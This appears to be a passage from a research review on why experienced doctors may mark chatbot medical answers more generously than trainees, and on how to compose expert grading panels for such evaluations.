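When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, most people answer "two", even though they know it was Noah. *Moses, money, and multiple-choice* describes how Erickson and Mattson first demonstrated this "Moses illusion". Although they told participants that some questions might be distorted and unanswerable, people who knew the right name still gave the expected wrong answer to 52.3% of the distorted questions. The rate fell to 26.5% when the experimenters put the wrong name at the start of a statement and asked whether the statement was true or false.

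*The Moses illusion* explains the effect as a two-stage check. Readers first roughly compare the sentence with what they remember, and look closely only if the two seem not to match. Moses passes the rough comparison because he and Noah are both Old Testament figures who received divine commands involving water. People notice Nixon at once because he fails it. *Moses Illusions, Fast and Slow* (2025) revises this account, arguing that a correct and an incorrect intuition compete to determine the answer. In both accounts, readers miss the wrong word because it is closely related to the right one.

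Knowing a subject well makes readers less likely to miss an error, but they still miss some. In *Expertise effects in the Moses illusion*, Cantor and Marsh (2017) had graduate students of biology and history watch for errors while answering questions about both subjects. One question asked in which US state the forty-niners were searching for oil (they were after gold). The students fell for fewer errors in their own subject, but still fell for some, even when the wrong words were bold and underlined. According to an article in The Conversation, some biology graduate students will try to answer a question that says water has two atoms of helium, though history students do so more often.

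If graders read AI text in this way, the errors they are most likely to miss are near misses, such as a drug from the right family that doesn't work on this organism. Chatbots are prone to near misses because they choose words that usually appear in similar contexts. Graders may also miss a larger share of errors as chatbots improve. Bottoms, Eslick and Marsh (2010) found in *Memory and the Moses illusion* that readers caught more errors when errors were common, so a grader who sees one flawed answer in fifty may be less alert than one who sees ten.

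None of these experiments used AI text, and they don't fit the Hong Kong result well. In them, expertise made readers better at catching errors in their own field, which would lead specialists to mark flawed answers lower than trainees did. Case 11 also contained no wrong name to overlook; its worst fault was an omission.

### Supplying what the text leaves out

A specialist who reads about an infected collection in a thigh muscle probably thinks of surgery straight away. If the chatbot's plan recommends only wound care, the specialist may mentally add the surgery without noticing and grade the improved plan. A trainee who thinks of surgery less readily has to rely more on the text.

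This explanation is plausible but has little direct evidence. In the closest experiment, reported in *The Not-So-Dark Side of Expertise*, experts looked at logos, some from their own field, and later tried to identify the ones they had seen. They were more likely to answer "seen" for logos from their own field, whether or not the experimenters had shown them. They remembered these logos as well as the others, but could not tell whether a logo felt familiar from the experiment or from before. When the researchers used less familiar game photos, the experts remembered the ones from their own field better. The confusion therefore seems to arise with material an expert already knows well, such as most of a routine treatment plan.

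If specialists fill gaps, their marks should exceed trainees' marks most when the answer omits something. The five cases that Chiu and colleagues printed tend to fit this pattern, but they are too few to settle the question. The specialists' marks for harm were 2.3 and 1.7 points above the trainees' for the two omissions, and 1.3, 1.3 and 0.3 points above for the three wrong recommendations. Gap-filling explains the specialists' marks more naturally in case 30, where the answer left out surgery, than in case 11, where a reader would have had to supply a whole course of tuberculosis treatment.

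An experimenter could easily test this on AI text by taking each answer away after grading and asking the grader which treatments the answer recommended. Graders who fill gaps would "remember" steps the chatbot never mentioned, and if the explanation is right, specialists would do so more often than trainees.

### Feeling sure and not checking

People check what they doubt, so a grader whose doubts don't match the errors will check the wrong sentences. In *Do physicians know when their diagnoses are correct?* (2005), Friedman, Gatti and colleagues measured how well doctors' doubts match their mistakes. They gave nine summaries of difficult cases to each of 72 senior medical students, 72 senior residents and 72 faculty internists. Participants listed possible diagnoses for each case and, as a measure of confidence, said how likely they would be to seek help at that point.

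Confidence matched correctness only loosely in all three groups. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the students scored 0.349, the faculty 0.285 and the residents 0.227. When confidence and correctness did not match, residents were overconfident in 41% of cases, faculty in 36% and students in 25%, so the more common mistake in every group was to doubt a correct diagnosis. The faculty judged their own accuracy slightly better than the residents did, which is not what the Hong Kong gap would suggest.

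Doctors' confidence also changes little with the difficulty of a case. When 118 internists in the United States diagnosed written cases online, they got 55% of the easier ones right and only 6% of the harder ones, but their average confidence fell only from 7.2 to 6.4 out of 10. The more confident doctors asked for fewer additional tests.

People who think of themselves as experts can feel they recognize things that don't exist. In the experiments in *When Knowledge Knows No Bounds*, the more people believed they knew about finance, the more invented financial terms they claimed to know, regardless of how much they really knew. When the researchers raised people's opinion of their own geographical knowledge, those people claimed to be familiar with places that don't exist. The Association for Psychological Science's *Self-Proclaimed Experts More Vulnerable to the Illusion of Knowledge* describes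 a version in which 49 participants were told beforehand that some of the terms would be fake. Those who considered themselves experts were still more likely to claim knowledge of fake terms such as "meta-toxins". Chatbots sometimes invent a reference or a guideline, and specialists may be the readers most likely to feel they have seen it before. However, these experiments measured what people thought of their own knowledge, and a doctor with 19 years of practice also has considerable real knowledge.

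Experience often makes doctors more confident, but the evidence that it makes them overconfident is mixed:

- In *Diagnostic decisions of specialist optometrists exposed to ambiguous deep-learning outputs*, the more experienced optometrists were more confident in their diagnoses.
- In *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, the most experienced group was the most confident and also the most accurate.
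- In *Diagnostic accuracy and metacognition in dermatology*, medical students had the largest gap between confidence and success, while residents and board-certified dermatologists were about equally accurate.
- In *Knowledge, Confidence and Preparedness for Brain Death Determination*, anaesthesiology residents got 81% of the items right but were confident in only 64% of their answers. Even so, half of them were confident in at least one wrong answer.

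The experiments on optometrists and on ear infections involved real or pretended AI support for a diagnosis, which is a different task from grading written text.

If this cause also applies to AI text, specialists should be especially generous with marks that require checking. The mark "fully verified facts" required graders to compare statements with the case file, but a specialist who feels able to recognise a true statement on sight would be tempted to skip that step. In Hong Kong, specialists were more generous than trainees with both "fully verified facts" and "harmless", and the gap was proportionally larger for "fully verified facts".

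### Looking for one thing and missing another

Drew, Võ and Wolfe asked 24 radiologists to search lung scans for nodules and inserted a picture of a gorilla into the last scan. Only four of the radiologists noticed it. Psychologists call this inattentional blindness, which means missing something in plain view because one's attention is on another task. None of the 25 people without medical training noticed the gorilla either, though people often cite the experiment as a warning about experts.

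In *Does Expertise Reduce Rates of Inattentional Blindness?* (2022), Ekelund, Fernsund and colleagues combined this experiment with others, covering 14 samples and 1,153 people. They found that 56% of experts and 62% of novices missed the unexpected object, a difference that chance could easily explain. The object's relevance to the experts' work made no notable difference. Individual experiments had conflicting results. Two-thirds of experienced police officers noticed a pistol on a dashboard during a simulated traffic stop, compared with 42% of trainees. But in a simulated operation, about a third of certified anaesthesiologists noticed when the patient's head moved or a catheter leaked, compared with about 60% of medical students.

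Robson and Tangen (2023), in *The invisible 800-pound gorilla*, suggest one reason for the conflicting results. They asked 40 fingerprint analysts and 40 novices to compare prints, and hid a gorilla in one print of the last pair. When the gorilla was small and near the edge, six of 20 analysts and four of 20 novices noticed it. When it was large and looked like thickened ridges, only two of 20 analysts noticed it, compared with nine of 20 novices. Analysts learn to ignore thick ridges, which come from finger pressure and do little to identify the person. They still got 93% of their comparisons right, against 69% for the novices. The result for the large gorilla is fragile, because the difference is no longer significant if one counts only the people who noticed it before the experimenters asked.

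The best evidence for written text comes from *Don't blink* (Kates, Perche and colleagues, 2021). The researchers gave 90 doctors four radiology reports and three minutes per report to describe the abnormalities. One report contained a sentence that did not belong. For half of the doctors, it was a line from the television series *Doctor Who*, and 75% of them pointed it out. For the rest, it was a normal finding from an eye examination, inserted into a description of the spine, and only 22% pointed it out. Some may have noticed it and not thought it worth mentioning, but the contrast suggests that an out-of-place statement is much harder to spot when it sounds medical, as nearly everything in a chatbot's answer does.

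Faculty did somewhat better than residents in that experiment (61% against 43%), but the difference was not statistically significant. Inattention probably causes graders of all ranks to miss errors in AI text, although the experiment did not include any AI text. Inattention is not a good reason to expect specialists to miss more errors than other graders.

### Trusting confident prose

Hunton, The and Ilgen (2026) argue in *The arc of uncertainty across clinicians' interactions with AI* that a confidently worded answer can make a doctor feel that a question is settled when it isn't. Doctors usually become more watchful when something feels wrong, and smooth prose may prevent that feeling. The argument is based on earlier research on how doctors handle uncertainty, not on an experiment with chatbot answers.

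In a survey reported in *But it sounded confident*, Denecke and Gabarron (2026) showed 115 members of the public 15 short exchanges in which a chatbot gave advice about problems such as chest pain and heartburn. The advice was accurate in ten of the exchanges, and the tone and the presence of a disclaimer varied. Inaccurate advice lowered trust by two points on a seven-point scale. A tentative tone made little difference, partly because people thought the chatbot sounded confident however it phrased its advice. Disclaimers only sometimes made people more willing to seek a second opinion.

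Participants still missed many of the errors. For a headache with disturbed vision, 36% agreed that the inaccurate advice was accurate, 42% disagreed and the rest were neutral. The survey can't isolate the effect of tone, because Denecke and Gabarron did not vary tone, accuracy and disclaimers independently, and everyone saw the exchanges in the same order. The researchers also decided which advice was accurate without asking a clinician. The survey gives reason to doubt that an assertive tone fools everybody, but it can't show how a specialist would react.

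Researchers have tested doctors on another kind of overconfident text, research abstracts whose conclusions overstate the results. Boutron and colleagues found that researchers who read such an abstract were more likely to think the treatment worked. Researchers in a later Japanese trial concluded that primary care doctors judged abstracts soundly even when the conclusion was overstated, as long as the abstract reported the main result properly. Tsujimoto, Aoki and colleagues (2019), in *Physician characteristics associated with proper assessment of overstated conclusions in research abstracts*, then used the Japanese data to see which doctors did best. Their analysis is the closest parallel to the Hong Kong study, because doctors with different amounts of experience marked both flawed and sound texts.

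Each of the 567 doctors read one abstract and rated the validity of its conclusion from 0 to 10. If a rating below 5 counts as a flag, the doctors flagged 56% of the overstated abstracts and 43% of the sound ones. This is only slightly better than chance, which makes the trial's original conclusion seem generous.

A doctor's odds of flagging an overstated abstract fell by a third for every ten years since graduation. Years since graduation made no detectable difference to the marks for sound abstracts. The more senior doctors therefore seem to have been less sensitive to errors, not just more lenient. The Hong Kong specialists had 14 more years of experience than the trainees. If the Japanese estimate applied to them, a specialist would have about a 46% chance of flagging a flawed text that a trainee had a 60% chance of flagging.

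Doctors who had led clinical research showed a different pattern:

| | Had led research | Had not led research |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated abstracts flagged | 71 of 106 (67%) | 88 of 180 (49%) |
| Sound abstracts flagged | 47 of 94 (50%) | 75 of 187 (40%) |
| Sensitivity to errors (d') | 0.44 | 0.22 |
| Criterion (c) | −0.22 | 0.14 |

The values of d' and c are calculated from the published counts. The difference in d' is about as large as its standard error, so it could easily be chance, whereas the difference in c is more than three times its standard error. Experience leading research clearly made these doctors harsher, but it may not have made them better at telling good abstracts from bad ones.

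The study has weaknesses. Only about 11% of the invited doctors responded, half of the participants spent less than three minutes on the task, and Tsujimoto and colleagues describe their analysis as exploratory. Confident wording also may not have been what misled the senior doctors. To catch the flaw, a reader had to compare the conclusion with the results a few lines above it, and the senior doctors may have done this less.

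The chatbots' marks in Hong Kong did not simply follow the length of their answers. Specialists and trainees also graded the same answers, so length or polish could explain the gap between their marks only if it impressed specialists more, and nobody has shown that it does.

### Settling on an answer too early

A grader who likes the first half of an answer may read the second half less critically. This would combine anchoring, which means sticking to a first impression, with confirmation bias, which means looking mainly for evidence that supports it. The chatbots in Hong Kong had to list the patient's problems first and give a management plan near the end, so a good problem list could have made graders somewhat more lenient toward a dangerous plan.

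Crowley, Legowski and colleagues (2012) measured such biases directly in *Automated detection of heuristics and biases among pathologists in a computer-based system*. They had 71 pathologists diagnose rare skin diseases from digital slides, 2,230 cases in total. Participants recorded each finding, each hypothesis and the final diagnosis as they went, and software searched the sequence for patterns that matched a bias. For example, it recorded anchoring bias when a participant proposed a disease, entered findings that did not support it, and never changed the diagnosis.

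The pathologists got only 37% of diagnoses right, with little difference between levels of training. About half of the wrong diagnoses came with at least one of the biases. Anchoring was about equally common at every level, and confirmation bias was rare. Search satisficing, which means stopping the search once one has found something, was the only bias that clearly varied with training, and it was more common among the more experienced pathologists. The median rate was 14% of cases for residents in their first two years, 27% for those in their third and fourth years, and 30% for the most experienced group.

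That supports the oversight paradox only tentatively. The top group was made up of fellows and doctors in their first two years as attending pathologists, so it was much closer to the Hong Kong trainees than to the specialists. The software recorded satisficing when someone went from a hypothesis to a wrong or incomplete diagnosis without entering a finding in between. But Crowley and colleagues had told participants not to enter steps they didn't use, and skilled pathologists may use fewer. An earlier study by Heller and colleagues, which used written cases, found the opposite, with first-year residents more likely to stop early than their seniors.

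Other evidence makes the mechanism plausible. *Inattentional blindness in medicine* notes that spotting one abnormality in an image can make a radiologist less likely to notice others. *The Mechanisms and Boundary Conditions of the Einstellung Effect in Chess* reports that a familiar checkmate holds chess players' attention, and suggests that radiologists may experience something similar. A grader of AI text might likewise find one fault, deduct a mark and miss a worse fault further down. This research used images and chess positions, so the idea still needs to be tested on AI text, for example by giving some graders the management plan first.

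### Knowledge that has gone out of date

Senior doctors trained longer ago, and some of what they learned is no longer right. *Systematic review* (2005) collected 62 evaluations of how doctors' knowledge or quality of care varied with their years in practice or age. Performance fell with experience on every outcome in 32 of the evaluations and rose on every outcome in only one.

Later research is less negative. *Physicians' clinical experience and its association with healthcare quality* found no clear link between experience and overall quality, but it did find that experienced doctors gave safer care, especially in surgery. Heybati, Jacox and colleagues (2026), in *Physician Age and Patient Outcomes*, reviewed 17 studies of 7.3 million patients. Patients of older surgeons generally had lower mortality, but the few studies of non-surgical care gave some evidence that patients of younger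 doctors did better. *Artificial Intelligence Outperforms Physicians in General Medical Knowledge* did find that scores on tests of general medical knowledge fall as the years since graduation increase, by between 4% in Spain and 10% in Portugal.

The causes are hard to identify. *Cognitive perspectives on maintaining physicians' medical expertise* points out that a doctor's age, time since training, experience with patients and specialisation all tend to increase together. What medical schools teach also changes. Tsujimoto and colleagues suggest that younger Japanese doctors were better at spotting overstated abstracts because a curriculum proposed in 2001 had taught them to appraise evidence. If so, the difference comes from when the doctors trained and has little to do with ageing.

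Specialists with outdated knowledge might approve old advice that is now wrong, but they might also mark down new advice that is right. Trainees would therefore sometimes give the higher mark, whereas in Hong Kong the specialists' average was higher for every chatbot and every quality. The errors in the five printed cases also don't depend on recent discoveries.

### Marking the advice as a colleague would use it

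The specialists may instead have noticed the faults and counted on other doctors to correct them, while the trainees may have imagined someone following the advice exactly as written.

Experienced doctors may also accept a wider range of treatments. In *Management of chronic spontaneous urticaria*, a survey of doctors who treat a form of long-lasting hives, 12.7% of those with more than 19 years of experience said they did not follow the guidelines, compared with 4.1% of the rest. Some of these experienced doctors may have been out of date, and others may have had good reasons that a less experienced doctor would not recognise. Doctors who depart from guidelines will probably be more tolerant of a chatbot that does the same.

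This explanation should apply mainly to the marks for harm, because a sensible colleague can make a bad plan less dangerous but can't make a false statement fit the patient's case. Yet the specialists also marked factual consistency more generously, and by a larger ratio. The explanation also doesn't justify the marks in case 11. A ward team asks for an infectious disease consultation because it needs help with the infection, so one can't count on it to notice that the tuberculosis treatment is missing.

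Nobody seems to have tested this on AI text. An experimenter could ask graders to mark each answer twice, first for the harm it would do if the team followed it exactly and then for the harm the graders expect in practice. If specialists and trainees agreed on the first mark but differed on the second, the specialists would have seen the errors.

### Which causes fit the gap between specialists and trainees

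The table ranks the causes by how well they explain why specialists gave higher marks than trainees. The order is a judgement, since no experiment has compared the causes.

| Rank | Cause | How it changes with experience | Evidence from AI output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Feeling sure and not checking | Confidence often rises; evidence on overconfidence is mixed | Optometrists using AI, but not marking text |
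| 2 | Supplying missing steps | Should increase, since it takes knowledge | None |
| 3 | Relying on a colleague to correct the advice | Plausibly increases | None |
| 4 | Settling too early | One bias increased among pathologists; an earlier study found the reverse | None |
| 5 | Outdated knowledge | Increases in many studies, but should lower some marks too | None on marking AI text |
| 6 | Trusting confident prose | Unclear | A survey of the public |
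| 7 | Attention on something else | No reliable change | None |
| 8 | Reading for the gist | Decreases in one's own field | None |

Unchecked confidence ranks first among the explanations because it could raise marks on all four qualities, and because the specialists' lead was proportionally larger for "fully verified facts" than for "harmless". The Japanese abstracts also support it, if the senior doctors missed the overstatements because they compared less. The main evidence against it is that the faculty in the experiment by Friedman and colleagues were no worse than the residents at judging their own diagnoses. Supplying missing steps better explains the two most alarming cases, but it has no direct evidence and doesn't explain why specialists would also be more generous about facts. The two causes could easily work together, since a specialist who supplies a missing step and doesn't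 go back to the text won't discover that the text left it out.

The causes at the bottom of the table may still account for more missed errors than those at the top, because they affect every reader. Replacing specialists with trainees would not reliably reduce inattention and would probably make the Moses illusion worse.

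## Choosing graders: what comparisons by experience show

The Hong Kong specialists gave marks about 0.75 of a point higher than the trainees did. An organiser who expected this of all specialists would hesitate to put them on a panel. Other researchers, however, have mostly found a smaller difference in the opposite direction, with less experienced graders giving higher marks. Their groups range from students to professors, and none of these studies repeats the Hong Kong comparison of several specialists with several trainees in the same field.

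The evidence also covers two tasks that are easy to confuse. In some studies, people grade a finished AI answer, as the Hong Kong doctors did. In others, they make their own decision, such as a diagnosis, with an AI suggestion in view. Decisions are easier to study because researchers can use cases with a known diagnosis and count the mistakes. To commit to a diagnosis, a doctor must form a view of the case, but a grader can give an answer a 4 without working out what the patient needs. A doctor who resists bad suggestions when diagnosing may therefore still miss the same errors when grading.

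### Marking a finished answer

The largest comparison of marks by graders' experience is a Polish study, *Performance of ChatGPT in Pediatric Audiology as Rated by Students and Experts* (Ratuszniak, Gos and colleagues, 2025). In it, 20 students and 16 professionals marked ChatGPT 3.5's answers to 20 questions about children's hearing. The students were in the third year of a bachelor's degree. Ten of the professionals had at least 20 years of experience, but only two were medical doctors; the rest were hearing care professionals and scientists.

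On a scale from 1 to 5, students gave higher average ratings than professionals for correctness (4.00 against 3.69), completeness (3.88 against 3.48) and language (4.04 against 3.61). The differences in completeness and language were statistically significant, and the difference in correctness was just short of significance (p = 0.059). The analysis treated the 36 graders as a sample from a larger population, so these p-values, unlike the Hong Kong ones, are evidence about other students and professionals.

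Ratuszniak and colleagues suggest that the less people know about a field, the more a well-written answer impresses them. The study had no reference standard, so the professionals may instead have been too harsh. One question concerned the yellow and blue certificates that Polish children receive after hearing screening. ChatGPT explained them when asked in Polish, but when asked in English it said it had no specific information. Across both groups, the Polish answer averaged 4.69 for correctness and the English one 1.64, with no significant difference between students and professionals. The students could therefore give low marks to an obvious failure. Their more generous ratings on other questions may mean that they didn't know enough to see subtler faults, or that they judged ordinary answers by milder standards.

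The Polish marks also varied among graders of similar standing. Within each group, the graders' averages for correctness had a standard deviation of nearly 0.5, more than the gap of 0.31 between the groups. If the Hong Kong doctors varied as much and seniority had no effect, two groups of three would differ by at least 0.75 of a point about one time in 20. The Hong Kong gap is therefore larger than chance differences in who was recruited would usually produce, but chance remains a possible explanation.

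In Berlin, the gap between junior and senior graders was much smaller. Eminovic, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Radiology Resident Education and Clinical Decision-Making With Large Language Models*, had seven radiology residents mark answers from ChatGPT-o1 and DeepSeek-R1 to 27 written questions. The four juniors were in their second year and the three seniors in their third to fifth, so even the seniors were trainees. The juniors' marks averaged 4.15 overall and the seniors' 4.08, a difference that chance could easily explain.

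The groups differed more on ChatGPT-o1, which both rated lower than DeepSeek-R1. The juniors gave it 3.81 and the seniors 3.63 (p = 0.02). Working back from the overall averages, the juniors gave DeepSeek-R1 about 4.49 and the seniors about 4.53. The gap between the models was about 0.68 points for the juniors and 0.90 for the seniors, as we would expect if the seniors noticed more of ChatGPT-o1's faults. But with four juniors and three seniors, a two-sided permutation test on the residents' averages could not give a p-value below 0.057, so the published 0.02 is weak evidence about other residents.

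The Berlin residents also had reference answers, which two experienced radiologists had checked. These answers may have narrowed the gap by giving the juniors knowledge they lacked. Eminovic and colleagues had no one grade without them, so the size of any such effect is unknown.

A German study of advice about medicines is sometimes easy to mistake for a comparison of three groups. Krichevsky, Engeli and colleagues (2025), in *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, report results for a "beginner", an "advanced" and an "expert" evaluator, but each label stands for one person. All three read 70 real questions that doctors and students had sent to a hospital's drug information centre, each with an answer from ChatGPT 3.5 and one from the centre's physicians. For every answer, they recorded whether they had found anything factually wrong:

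| Evaluator | Experience | ChatGPT answers with an error | Physicians' answers with an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner | 1 year, resident in internal medicine and toxicology | 32 of 70 (45.7%) | 4 of 70 (5.7%) |
| Advanced | 4 years, resident in internal medicine | 23 of 70 (32.9%) | 5 of 70 (7.1%) |
| Expert | 23 years, specialist in clinical pharmacology | 39 of 70 (55.7%) | 12 of 70 (17.1%) |

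Krichevsky and colleagues write that the detection rates reflected the evaluators' expertise. The expert found the most errors, but the beginner, with one year of experience, found more in ChatGPT's answers than the advanced evaluator, with four. The expert also flagged three times as many of the physicians' answers as the beginner did, which suggests that the difference between them was partly strictness. If every ChatGPT answer is counted as flawed and every physician's answer as sound, sensitivity (d') is 1.47 for the beginner, 1.02 for the advanced evaluator and 1.09 for the expert, differences small enough to be due to chance. This is only a rough check, because some ChatGPT answers were presumably fine and the physicians' answers had real gaps.

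The evaluators' agreement on which answers contained errors was low (Krippendorff's alpha = 0.486), perhaps partly because they sometimes counted an omission as a factual error. ChatGPT's answers had a median length of 186 words, against 77 for the physicians', and the evaluators recognised at least 69 of the 70 despite an attempt to hide their source. They could therefore have marked these answers down because they came from a chatbot. The expert was also the only pharmacologist among the three, so it is unclear whether the higher count came from 23 years of practice or from working in the right field.

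Ranking avoids the problem of leniency because every grader has to award one first place, one second and one third. In *Assessment of Physician Preferences for Large Language Model–Generated Responses Across Geographic Regions*, Brooks, Blankson and colleagues asked 52 physicians to rank answers from GPT-4.0, Meta AI and a verified physician to questions patients had posted on Reddit. Physicians at every level of experience ranked the human answers last on average. Those with less than five years in practice gave GPT-4.0 a mean rank of 1.58, where 1 is best. The nine physicians with more than 15 years gave the human answers a mean rank of 2.62.

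This agreement makes it less likely that only senior or only junior doctors like chatbot prose. However, Brooks and colleagues did not establish which answers were correct, and they did not run statistical tests on the subgroups because they were so small. The physicians on Reddit were also volunteers and may have put less effort into their answers than doctors would in a clinic.

Some medical knowledge seems necessary to tell good answers from mediocre ones. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) had five physicians and ten lay people rate the same answers by ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro to 30 patients' questions. The physicians saw clear differences between the models and rated ChatGPT highest for accuracy and completeness. The lay people rated all three favourably, with little difference between them. Among ChatGPT's answers, they found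 the ones that physicians considered more accurate and complete harder to understand.

The study can't show which group was more lenient, because the physicians judged accuracy and harm while the lay people judged trustworthiness, clarity and whether they could act on the advice. It's also uncertain whether the physicians caught most of the errors. They flagged an invented fact only once in 450 readings. The answers may have contained almost none, but the five physicians worked in fields such as radiology, dermatology and anaesthetics, and they may have missed errors in answers to patients' questions outside those fields.

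These results do not support a general rule that senior graders are more generous. In the Japanese experiment with research abstracts, senior doctors flagged fewer overstated conclusions, which fits that pattern. The Polish study found the opposite, but it compared undergraduates with professionals. Undergraduates may mark generously because they lack knowledge and specialists because they don't check carefully enough, and trainees may be stricter than both. That would reconcile the Polish and Hong Kong results, but none of these studies had all three groups mark the same answers.

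### Deciding with an AI suggestion in view

When doctors make their own decisions, experience more often protects them. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and assign each a BI-RADS category, a standard label for how suspicious a mammogram looks. The radiologists saw suggested categories that they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

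| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the suggestion was wrong, the very experienced readers were right more than twice as often as the inexperienced ones, but they still got more than half of those mammograms wrong. Every reading came with a suggestion, so we can't tell how many mistakes each group would have made without one. Some of the gap may come from the very experienced readers being better at reading mammograms, rather than from their relying less on the suggestions.

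Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, points out that the AI was simulated, that its error rate was far above that of systems in clinical use, and that no patient would suffer from a mistake. So the experiment shows that radiologists at every level can be vulnerable, but not how often this happens in a clinic. Sánchez also describes an experiment in which physicians received the same wrong advice from either an AI or a human expert. Their accuracy fell about equally in both cases, so this kind of deference is not specific to machines.

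In a much larger study of skin diagnosis, *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) asked 623 lay people to tell melanoma from harmless moles in photographs. They also asked 153 primary care physicians to name the disease in photographs of many skin conditions. Some participants saw only the AI's prediction and its confidence, while others also saw an explanation, such as a paragraph from a language model.

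With the AI, the lay people's accuracy rose from 69.7% to 75.8%, because its predictions were usually right. When a prediction was wrong, their accuracy fell by 14.6 percentage points if they saw it without an explanation and by 21.1 if a language model had explained it. The physicians resisted wrong advice much better. Zewe reports in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that, according to Xu, this is because clinicians already have a diagnosis in mind and check the AI against it, while lay people use the explanation to form an opinion.

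The contrast between physicians and lay people is less impressive than it looks. Without AI, the physicians' first diagnosis was right 11.5% of the time, so wrong advice could lower their accuracy by at most 11.5 points. The lay people chose between two options and started near 70%, so their accuracy could fall much further. Xu and colleagues warn that the two tasks are not directly comparable.

They also gave the physicians' task to 320 medical students, which allows a fairer comparison. The students deferred more to wrong advice than the experienced physicians did, according to *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, Columbia DBMI's account of the version that *Nature Medicine* published in August 2026. The physicians averaged six years of practice, so their experience was closer to that of the Hong Kong trainees than to that of the specialists.

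A smaller study of autism referrals has a striking result but very little data. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, Leroy, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested 11 clinicians who had completed their medical training and ten who had not. Each read four children's records, two of them with software that highlighted relevant behaviours and suggested a diagnosis. When the suggestion was wrong, the trained clinicians were right 66.67% of the time and the others were right 0% of the time. When the suggestion was correct, the trained clinicians did slightly worse than the others, at 56.25% against 68.75%.

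The percentages for wrong suggestions come from four correct decisions out of six and none out of four. Leroy and colleagues report a significant interaction (p = 0.031), meaning that the effect of a wrong suggestion differed between the groups. But Fisher's exact test on those ten decisions gives a p-value of about 0.08. One of the two records with a wrong suggestion also contained a sentence, left in by mistake, stating that the child had autism. The result is compatible with the idea that training protects against wrong advice, but it is only weak evidence for that idea.

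Experts can also be too reluctant to accept good advice. In *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, Roser, Meinikheim and colleagues (2025) had 22 doctors judge videos of Barrett's oesophagus with and without AI. This condition is a change in the lining of the gullet that can lead to cancer. Roser and colleagues report that experts were significantly more likely than non-experts to abandon a correct diagnosis even though the AI agreed with it (p = 0.042).

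This finding depends on 11 decisions in which doctors switched from a right diagnosis to a wrong one although the AI was right. Experts made five of these switches among their 21 changed diagnoses, and non-experts made six among their 76. A chi-squared test on those 97 changes reproduces the published p-value, but it treats the changes as independent although a few doctors made them all. Doctors much more often kept a wrong diagnosis when the AI offered the correct one. Experts did so in 41 of 57 cases (72%) and non-experts in 113 of 183 (62%), a difference that chance could explain.

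The published counts show that when the AI contradicted a doctor's correct diagnosis, experts abandoned the diagnosis in five of 18 cases (28%) and non-experts in 15 of 52 (29%). Expertise therefore gave no visible protection against wrong advice in this study. There is also some doubt about who counted as an expert. Roser and colleagues report four experts and 18 non-experts, but the counts exactly match six experts and 16 non-experts making 47 decisions each.

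Experience may make little difference among people who are already specialists. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2024) reports that explanations improved dermatologists' diagnoses compared with AI predictions alone. Among the 61 dermatologists in that analysis, the improvement had almost no correlation with experience (−0.08). This correlation concerns how much explanations helped, not how well dermatologists resisted wrong ones.

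Experience helped against wrong suggestions in three of the four studies that tested it, which is hard to reconcile with the Hong Kong marks. The difference may depend on whether people see the AI's answer before forming their own view. Xu and colleagues had some participants decide before seeing the AI's suggestion and showed it to others from the start. When the AI was wrong, both physicians and lay people did worse if they saw its suggestion first. A grader nearly always sees the AI's answer before forming an independent view. If experienced doctors resist errors because they can compare the AI's answer with their own diagnosis, grading may remove much of their advantage. This is conjecture, since none of these researchers had the same doctors both grade AI answers and make their own decisions with AI suggestions.

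| Study | Task | People per group | Direction and size of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratuszniak and colleagues | Marking answers about children's hearing | 20 students, 16 professionals | Students higher by 0.31 for correctness and 0.40 for completeness |
| Eminovic and colleagues | Marking answers about radiology | 4 junior and 3 senior residents | Juniors higher by 0.07 overall and 0.18 for ChatGPT-o1 |
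| Krichevsky and colleagues | Finding errors in drug advice | 1 beginner, 1 advanced, 1 expert | Errors found in 46%, 33% and 56% of ChatGPT's answers |
| Brooks and colleagues | Ranking AI and human answers | 28 physicians with under 5 years in practice, 9 with 5–10, 6 with 10–15, 9 with over 15 | All groups ranked human answers last |
| Afolabi and colleagues | Marking answers to patients' questions | 5 physicians, 10 lay people | Only the physicians clearly separated the models |
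| Dratsch and colleagues | Reading mammograms with suggestions | 27 radiologists at three levels | 20%, 25% and 46% correct after wrong suggestions, rising with experience |
| Xu and colleagues | Diagnosing skin diseases with suggestions | 153 physicians, 320 medical students | Students deferred more to wrong suggestions |
| Leroy and colleagues | Deciding on autism referrals with suggestions | 11 trained clinicians, 10 still in training | 4 of 6 against 0 of 4 correct after wrong suggestions |
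| Roser and colleagues | Judging endoscopy videos with suggestions | 4 experts, 18 non-experts, as published | 28% and 29% of correct diagnoses lost after wrong suggestions |

### A rule for composing a panel

Since seniority is such an unreliable guide, it is safer to mix levels of experience than to bet on one. None of these studies compares one panel with another, so the following rule is a judgement. For an evaluation of specialist advice, recruit four specialists and four trainees, and have two of each read every answer:

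| Grader | Number on the panel | Readers per answer | Mainly there to catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist in the subject of the question | 4 | 2 | Wrong or missing treatment that only deep knowledge reveals, and unfair low marks for sound but unusual advice |
| Trainee in the later years of training in the same field | 4 | 2 | Contradictions with the case file, and missing steps that a specialist might supply without noticing |
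| Pharmacist, if the answers recommend drugs | 1 | 1 | Wrong doses, interactions and drugs that don't suit the patient |

Four specialists and four trainees are enough to test whether the two groups mark differently, and to keep one person's temperament from dominating a group's average. If the pairs rotate, each doctor reads only half of the answers but shares some with every other doctor, so the scores can be adjusted for how severely each doctor marks.

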